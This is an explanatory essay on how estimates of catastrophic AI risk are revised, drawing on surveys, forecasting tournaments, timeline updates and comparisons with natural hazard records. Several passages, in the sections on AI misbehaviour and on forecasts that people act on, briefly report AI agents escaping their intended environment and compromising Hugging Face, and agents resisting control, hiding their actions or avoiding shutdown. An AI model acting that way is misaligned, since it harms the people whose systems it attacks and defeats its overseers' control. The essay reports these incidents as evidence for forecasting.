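On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the 89 people who completed both surveys.

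On arrival, this self-selected audience already gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards the mean was 56.9%. Most people (61%) kept the same answer, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
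| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, much more than the mean. People had chosen from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. Once enough people had moved up, the median had to jump 20 points to the next midpoint.

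The danger from AI did not change during the evening, but some of the audience had not heard the arguments before. These newcomers changed their answers more than people who already knew the arguments, which is reasonable. Social pressure could have produced the same pattern, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted. The result for experts is based on two people, so it is weak evidence of how experts react to a talk.

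### When 241 language models agree

In November 2026 Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. The spread was this narrow partly because Kauk asked each model five times and averaged its answers. Based on the variation between runs, single answers would have had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, about a quarter of the researchers'.

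The models agree closely, but Kauk thinks they probably didn't reach their answers separately. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which may include the survey and its results, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models drew on the same sources, asking several of them provides hardly more evidence than asking one.

Statisticians can put a number on this. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

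n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth two independent estimates. With 0.9, they are worth 1.1. The true correlation is unknown, and the narrow spread cannot reveal it, because an error that all the models share does not make them disagree.

Some of Kauk's findings don't look like simple copying of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Newer models agreed with each other more closely but did not give higher estimates. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers persist.

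Human experts who have all read the same few reports and the same 5% headline are not fully independent either. Some respondents to future surveys may also consult a language model before answering, and its account of an old poll could influence their estimates.

### Telling a stable belief from a sticky answer

A stable belief should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the format of the question, and shift when something relevant changes. A sticky answer stays the same in both cases. Long deliberation doesn't show which of the two a person holds. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration hardly changed their estimates, which is equally consistent with a well-considered belief and a stubborn one.

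A better test is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a panelist gives a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 25% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panelist expects to raise the risk estimate to 8% if progress is rapid and lower it to 4% if it isn't, which is consistent with the current 5% because 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4% = 5%. In 2030 the researchers ask for the risk again without showing the old answers, and they ask a random half of the panel for odds instead of percentages. If progress has been rapid and the panelist still says 5%, they may be sticking to their earlier answer.

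One such case would prove little, because the panelist may have since heard good news about safety. The researchers can allow for this by comparing panelists who predicted a large change in their own estimate with those who predicted almost none. News that reaches everyone should affect both groups, but only the first should also react strongly to the pace of progress. If both groups' estimates change by the same amount, the panelists' predictions were not a guide to their real beliefs.

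LEAP's experts have already estimated the risk under both slow and rapid progress, which provides part of the data this test needs. The test would also require asking them directly how likely each pace is, and surveying the same people again once the pace is known.

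## What causes large revisions in AI risk estimates

People who revise their estimate of catastrophic AI risk by a large factor have usually changed their minds about something else first, such as how fast AI will advance or whether governments will act in time. Others have found a fault in their earlier reasoning. Several have given their reasons in public, so we can roughly estimate how large a revision each reason can justify.

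### Surprise at what AI can do

The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
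|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the superforecasters had expected the first olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

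Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. Three or four to one is a more realistic measure of the evidence in the experts' favour than about 65 to one, the product of the ratios in the last column, because the four questions were not independent. All four outcomes depended on how fast the same kind of AI improved.

Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but that optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to specialists' tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

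Surprises like these need not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks. One reason may be that sceptics and worried experts already agreed that very capable AI was coming. In the institute's 2023 collaboration between the two groups, the median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts. If a catastrophe requires such AI, someone who goes from 90% to 100% certain that it will arrive should multiply their estimate of the risk by only about 1.1 (1/0.9). A larger revision requires changing their mind about when it will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

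One-year forecasts made at the start of 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
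| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Three-quarters of these forecasters already gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The test scores gave them little reason to revise that estimate. Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the year's results did not favour either view.

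The forecasters did worse on a question more closely related to catastrophic risk. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats. Someone whose estimate of the overall risk depended on that doubt had good reason to raise their estimate.

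In 2026, forecasters were wrong in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. In February, two of the group's members found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), and in July they raised this to about 75%. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below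 4% even in their most aggressive model.

### Expected speed

In LEAP's June 2026 survey, both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters said the pace of progress matters because faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

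| Catastrophe by | Experts' median, slow progress | Experts' median, rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Suppose a forecaster accepts these medians and considers only the two scenarios. If the chance of rapid progress is w, the overall risk by 2100 is

(1 − w) × 2% + w × 10%.

This is 4% when w is 25%, as in the earlier example, and doubles to 8% when w is 75%. The same change in w raises the estimate for 2030 from 0.31% to 0.77%. That revision factor is larger, at 2.5, because near-term risk depends more on speed.

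Raising w, the probability of rapid progress, from 25% to 75% takes strong evidence. The odds have to go from three to one against to three to one in favour, so the evidence must be nine times as likely to appear if progress will be rapid as it would be otherwise. If it were only four times as likely, w would rise to 57% and the risk estimate to 6.6%.

A change in expected speed can also explain only a limited revision. On these figures, the estimate for 2100 stays between 2% and 10% at any expected speed, so a person who starts at 4% can multiply it by at most 2.5 without changing their view of how dangerous each scenario is. An increase from 4% to 20% would need another explanation as well.

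The calculation is an approximation because it combines medians from different questions, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. The example below uses invented experts to show how this can cause errors.

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 50% | 3.5% |
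| C | 4% | 20% | 25% | 8% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 25% | 3.5% |

Combining the first three medians gives 4%, but the median of the experts' overall estimates is 3.5%. The gap could be larger in a real panel, especially if the people who expect rapid progress also rate its danger highest. The calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario. If the extra weight on rapid progress came from that scenario rather than the slow one, the estimate would probably rise by less.

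### How society responds

An estimate can fall because people have started taking the danger seriously. The best-documented examples come from the 2023 collaboration between worried experts and sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed. In the earlier tournament, the 11 sceptics had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The researchers expected the 11 worried participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and was asked to summarise that person's views. The participants and researchers also suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", which are questions that will be answered by 2030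 and whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of the four most promising.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. Another sceptic's estimate rose only because the first figure contained a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

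Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of policymakers and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because an agreement to slow or stop AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted to having largely left it out before. The last revision was only partly a reaction to news, since the participant could have thought about regulation earlier.

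Of the other three, one revised their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no explanation. The third now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That person's estimate fell, but they may have been just as worried about AI as before.

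The cruxes show what participants thought would change their minds. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The worried group cared more about whether research on controlling AI succeeded. One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

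Some individuals expected much larger revisions. At least half of each group had a question that was, by the researchers' measure, at least as informative as those in the following examples. A worried person who puts the risk at 25% has a 20% chance of good news that lowers the estimate to 6.2%; otherwise it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% has a 20% chance of bad news that raises the estimate to 3.4%; otherwise it falls to 0.4%. A single discovery could therefore change either person's estimate by a factor of three or four without bringing the two groups close to agreement.

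Another of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their estimates. The researchers think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared, though conformity could also explain it. Either way, a few early revisions can lead many other people to revise their estimates.

In June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as such a restriction because the models had already been released, but it was still new evidence about how far a government would go.

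The response also depends partly on the estimates. If an estimate of 20% leads governments to impose controls that cut the risk to 5%, the later estimate is lower because governments acted on the first one.

### Changes in the argument or the model

Forecasters often estimate AI risk by multiplying several probabilities, so small changes to each one can produce a large revision in the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The overall risk is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. If the forecaster raises each probability to 70%, the overall risk rises to about 11.8%, two and a half times as high.

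Joe Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled from 5%, and expecting AI sooner cannot fully explain the increase. Certainty that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070 would have raised it only to about 8%, so he must also have come to think that such AI would be more dangerous.

Correcting an input changes an estimate only if the estimate depends on that input. Toby Ord corrected the rate of Toba-sized eruptions by a factor of ten, but his estimate of existential risk from supervolcanoes stayed the same because it did not depend on that rate.

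The AI Futures Project has explained its revisions in more detail than most forecasters, although the revisions concern dates rather than the chance of catastrophe. A January 2026 post traced how its members' forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*, and Longterm Wiki describes the changes as gradual rather than dramatic. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for when coding will be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

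In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had improved their model by adding data on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Less than three months later, the METR study came out and they made by far their largest revision of the year. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

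The November revision combined new evidence with doubts about the old model. A result that a model thought very unlikely is evidence against the model itself. Suppose forecasters are 90% sure of a model that gives some result a 4% chance, and the only alternative gives it 40%. If the result occurs, their confidence in the model should fall to

0.9 × 4% / (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40%) ≈ 47%.

They then also have to base every other forecast partly on the alternative. Lifland and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong with their model but had not reached firm conclusions when they published the new dates.

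Others disputed how new the evidence was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the METR study as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argued that many people who revised their forecasts afterwards were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. This may be unfair to people who had reasons to distrust a company's account of its own progress, because the outside investigation gave them new evidence.

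Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts are too aggressive. AI forecasters often measure a system's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. According to Naam, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times those Google recorded. METR also relied partly on an index of benchmark scores to measure the acceleration, so the November revision is open to similar doubt. If benchmarks exaggerate how much AI helps with real research, some forecasters will have to push their dates back again.

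People who accept the METR report can still draw different conclusions about the danger. Davidson's views, described in *Updates from METR report* (2026), changed a great deal on how soon AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately on whether progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. Both changes raise the likelihood of a catastrophe that requires full automation and continued acceleration, so a single report can raise two of the probabilities that a forecaster multiplies together.

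By late November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040.

Forecasters sometimes revise their estimates without new evidence. In a comment on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first placed their views between those of two project members, then checked the numbers and found this was wrong. The forecaster had moved to slightly later dates mostly by thinking more carefully, and said that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

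### Two public statements in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The next day Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and published his own estimates. Hubinger's and Christiano's statements differ in how far they support the conclusion news readers might have drawn, that experts had suddenly become much more worried.

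Hubinger's estimate looks more like an old view reaching a wide audience for the first time than a revision. Axios gives no earlier figure from him and points out that influential people in AI had made similar estimates for years. "Over 10%" is also only a lower limit, so if Hubinger gives 15% next year, it may not be a revision.

News reports differ on what Hubinger's 10% estimate means. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) attaches the condition "without proper safeguards", while Axios presents 10% as Hubinger's overall estimate. Someone who gives 10% without safeguards and thinks safeguards are fairly likely would have a lower overall estimate.

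Christiano described a change of mind in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), writing that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but added that these figures did not come from a model that produces "precise or stable estimates". His reasons were the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. He thought AI might fully automate AI research in several months to several years, and that this could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

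Christiano's concern about AI was not new. He co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have outlined back then, apart from the timing. The main change was therefore in when he expected the danger to arrive. A change in timing can multiply a one-year risk estimate many times over while barely affecting an estimate for the whole century.

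Ten weeks later, headlines reported a second statement from Christiano as a risk of about 10%. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Exactly 10% would be 2.5 times September's figure of 4%. But 4% also fits his description, because it is proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times smaller) than to 1% (four times larger). The headlines may have presented a rough statement of scale as a revision.

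Other evidence suggests that his estimate did go up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Very little of any rise would have been predictable in September. His September figures imply a risk of about 6% a year for the second and third years, so moving the one-year period forward by ten weeks should have raised the estimate only from 4% to about 4.4%.

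Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies did not slow down, and the risk of takeover at "significantly more than" 10% if they went ahead without precautions. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply more than a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. His estimate of takeover risk for the coming year could therefore halve if a technical obstacle halved the chance of superintelligence in that time, even if he still thought superintelligence just as dangerous.

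### Evidence that AI systems misbehave

Researchers have long suspected that training AI agents by rewarding them for success at tasks could lead them to resist human control and hide what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent public incidents of AI misbehaviour suggested this was not just a theoretical possibility. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and mainly feared what would happen if AI improved itself to superintelligence, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news report.

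The same incident should change some people's estimates far more than others'. Suppose two people agree that a serious incident had an 80% chance of occurring by now if advanced AI is hard to control, and a 10% chance if it is easy to control. Before any incident, one thinks there is a 5% chance that it is hard to control, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance. After an incident, the first person's figure should rise to about 30% and the second's to about 92%. If a catastrophe is possible only when AI is hard to control, the first person's estimate of the risk grows about sixfold, while the second's grows only about one and a half times. This is consistent with the sceptics' claim in 2023 that demonstrations would move them more than arguments.

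The more surprising an incident would be if AI were easy to control, the more it should change an estimate. Testers sometimes set up situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and if even a fairly safe system would fail such a test, the failure is only weak evidence of danger. An uneventful period is also evidence, and the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration expected to become less worried if testers had found no dangerous abilities by 2030.

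Incidents can also lower estimates by provoking a response. According to TMTPost, Coxon described a recent attack by an AI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning that should push AI laboratories to coordinate. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who expects such a response could conclude from a serious incident that AI is harder to control than they had thought, and still leave their estimate of catastrophe unchanged.

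## How far the natural hazard record applies to AI

Estimates of natural hazards have changed by amounts ranging from a few percent to a factor of more than ten. AI risk differs from these hazards in four ways that affect how much an estimate is likely to change: the danger itself changes, there are no past catastrophes to study, experts do not share a model, and people may act on the forecasts. Some of these differences should make revisions larger and others smaller.

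### A changing danger and no past cases

Old observations of an asteroid stay useful because its path hardly changes, but test results for AI go out of date much sooner. If testers find that none of this year's systems can copy itself and avoid shutdown, forecasters learn much less about the systems of 2035 than about this year's.

For a question with a fixed date, a changing danger spreads the movement in a forecaster's estimate over more time. Astronomers needed two months to rule out an Earth impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4, while estimates of AI risk by 2100 could keep changing for decades. The total movement that a rational forecaster should expect by the time the answer is known stays the same, because it depends only on the starting estimate. But estimates of the risk per year can rise and fall repeatedly as companies release stronger systems and researchers develop better safeguards,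 so in the long run a changing danger implies more revision than natural hazards show.

Many of the large revisions to natural hazard estimates came from correcting old records, such as the eruption database. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be revised this way because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to correct. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases for judging a new one. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

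Narayanan and Kapoor also think there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about the risk, so forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people held when they entered the field. If so, AI estimates could be steadier than natural hazard estimates without being more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor may overstate this, since METR's 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic changed several forecasters' views considerably, although mainly about timing.

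A first major AI disaster would also add much more to the record than another eruption would, because it would take the count from zero to one, while one more eruption would add less than 0.1% to the eruption database. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, LEAP's experts see a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance they give such an event by 2050, this implies a chance of about 15% by 2031, so several years will most likely pass without this kind of evidence.

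### No agreed model, and forecasts that people act on

Space agencies use much the same method to calculate the odds that an asteroid will hit Earth, but AI experts share no comparable method. In its 2023 collaboration between worried experts and sceptics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

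Because there is no agreed model of AI risk, someone who switched from one of these starting points to the other could change their estimate by a factor of more than 100, far more than in most natural hazard revisions. Such switches should be rare, though, because few observations in the next several years will test whether the world usually changes slowly.

A forecast of AI risk can also change the outcome, because AI companies and governments can respond to a warning much more easily than anyone can deflect an asteroid. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI, and more than 70% said a serious accident was the most likely trigger for changes in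 how governments control it.

Suppose an accident would raise a forecaster's estimate from 5% to 15% if nobody responded. If there is an even chance that governments will react strongly enough to bring the risk back down to 5%, the estimate should rise only to 10%. The forecaster would then revise it again on learning whether governments acted. A strong response is far from guaranteed. According to Axios, the Trump administration regarded a slowdown as a danger in itself because China would not pause.

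### What humanity's survival rules out

Past survival limits the total natural risk of extinction, including from hazards that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derive the limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is

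P(survival) = e^(−μt).

At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, only about one species in a million would last 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, one in ten would last that long, so the true rate is probably below that too. These limits are about 0.7% and 0.1% per century. If the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, has faced the same rate, the second limit drops to about 0.01%.

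Estimates for individual hazards can change a great deal without affecting this limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years. The second rate is about 65 times as high. (The range that Mason and colleagues gave in 2004 implies a smaller increase.)

At the higher rate, about 12 such eruptions would have happened during humanity's 200,000 years. If each had carried more than a 20% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving them all. Anyone who concludes that these eruptions are more common should therefore also conclude that each is less likely to cause extinction, which leaves the limit on the total risk unchanged.

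One objection is that only survivors can look back at their own history, so a long past might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which early humans had to develop language, writing or science before they could study their past. If these abilities could develop at any time, high extinction rates would mean that most species that survived to develop them did so quickly and would see only a short past. In the simplest model, accounting for this bias raises the 1-in-14,000 limit by a factor of only about 1.2, however slowly such abilities usually develop.

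The bias can be severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limit also agrees with the record of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

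Humanity's long survival sets no such limit on the risk from AI, because earlier humans never faced it. A constant risk that adds up to 5% by 2100 is about 1 in 1,400 a year, ten times the highest natural rate consistent with that survival. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving the four years since the release of ChatGPT rules out only a risk above about 44% a year, and AI has changed too much in that time for a single rate to mean much.

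The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert thinks AI accounts for about two-thirds of this century's risk of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. A change in the AI estimate can therefore change the estimate of total risk.

### When the argument may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the overall probability of a catastrophe X as

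P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate should be about 1,000 times the report's, with almost all of the risk coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

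Serious mistakes in scientific calculations are common enough to matter. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years. In 1999, physicists put the risk that an American particle collider would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

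That argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so correcting a flaw can also lower an estimate. In a more extreme case, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When an estimate is that small, the chance of an error in the physics matters far more than the estimate itself.

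The same doubt has much less effect on an estimate of 5%. The table applies the formula to three calculated risks, first with a very reliable argument and then with one that has an even chance of being flawed.

| Calculated risk | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw; 1 in 1,000 risk if flawed | 1 in 2 chance of a flaw; 1% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a million (1,000 times higher) | 0.5% (5 million times higher) |
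| One in a million | Two in a million (twice as high) | 0.5% (5,000 times higher) |
| 5% | 4.995% (almost unchanged) | 3% (0.6 times as high) |

When the calculated risk is tiny, almost any mistake will have made the risk look smaller than it is. An estimate of 5% can be too high or too low. If the argument behind it had a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 20% in that case, the estimate would rise to 12.5%.

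Allowing for the chance that the other group is right changes sceptics' estimates proportionally more than those of worried experts. If a sceptic's reasoning implies a 0.12% risk, but they see a one-in-ten chance that the worried group's 20% is right, they should give about 2.1%, which is almost 18 times as high. A worried expert who gives the sceptics the same one-in-ten chance should only go from 20% to 18%. Some forecasters may have already made this allowance in their answers, and they should not make it again.

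The calculation depends heavily on how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, which is very hard to estimate. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post, objects to assigning non-trivial probabilities to implausible claims without substantial new evidence. The objection is fair, since anyone could make a remote danger look serious by choosing a high enough value for this probability. Ord and colleagues accept that they have very little idea what the value should be for a collider. For trivial acts such as dropping a pencil, they reply that no plausible mechanism leads to disaster, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that worries about tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, because the claimed risks are much larger.

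### How far 5% and 10% might move in five years

The past record and the movement formula together give a rough projection. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% or 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the question stays the same. If the forecaster reasons consistently, the expected change in the estimate is zero. For simplicity, suppose also that five years of news will either multiply the estimate p by some factor k or divide it by k.

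For the expected change to be zero, the chance of a rise must be 1/(k + 1). The expected squared change is then p²(k − 1)²/k. Dividing this by the starting uncertainty, p(1 − p), gives the share of the uncertainty that the news removes:

share removed = p/(1 − p) × (k − 1)²/k.

This formula converts the revision factors from other fields into amounts of learning. The repeated expert panels on sea level and Yucca Mountain changed their estimates by a factor of about two or less. A twofold change in either direction removes 2.6% of the uncertainty behind a 5% estimate and 5.6% of that behind a 10% estimate. Estimates for two Californian faults changed by a factor of about three, which corresponds to removing 7% and 15%. A tenfold change, like some that followed a new analysis of old hazard records, corresponds to removing 43% and 90%. Five years of ordinary news about AI is therefore unlikely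 to produce a tenfold change.

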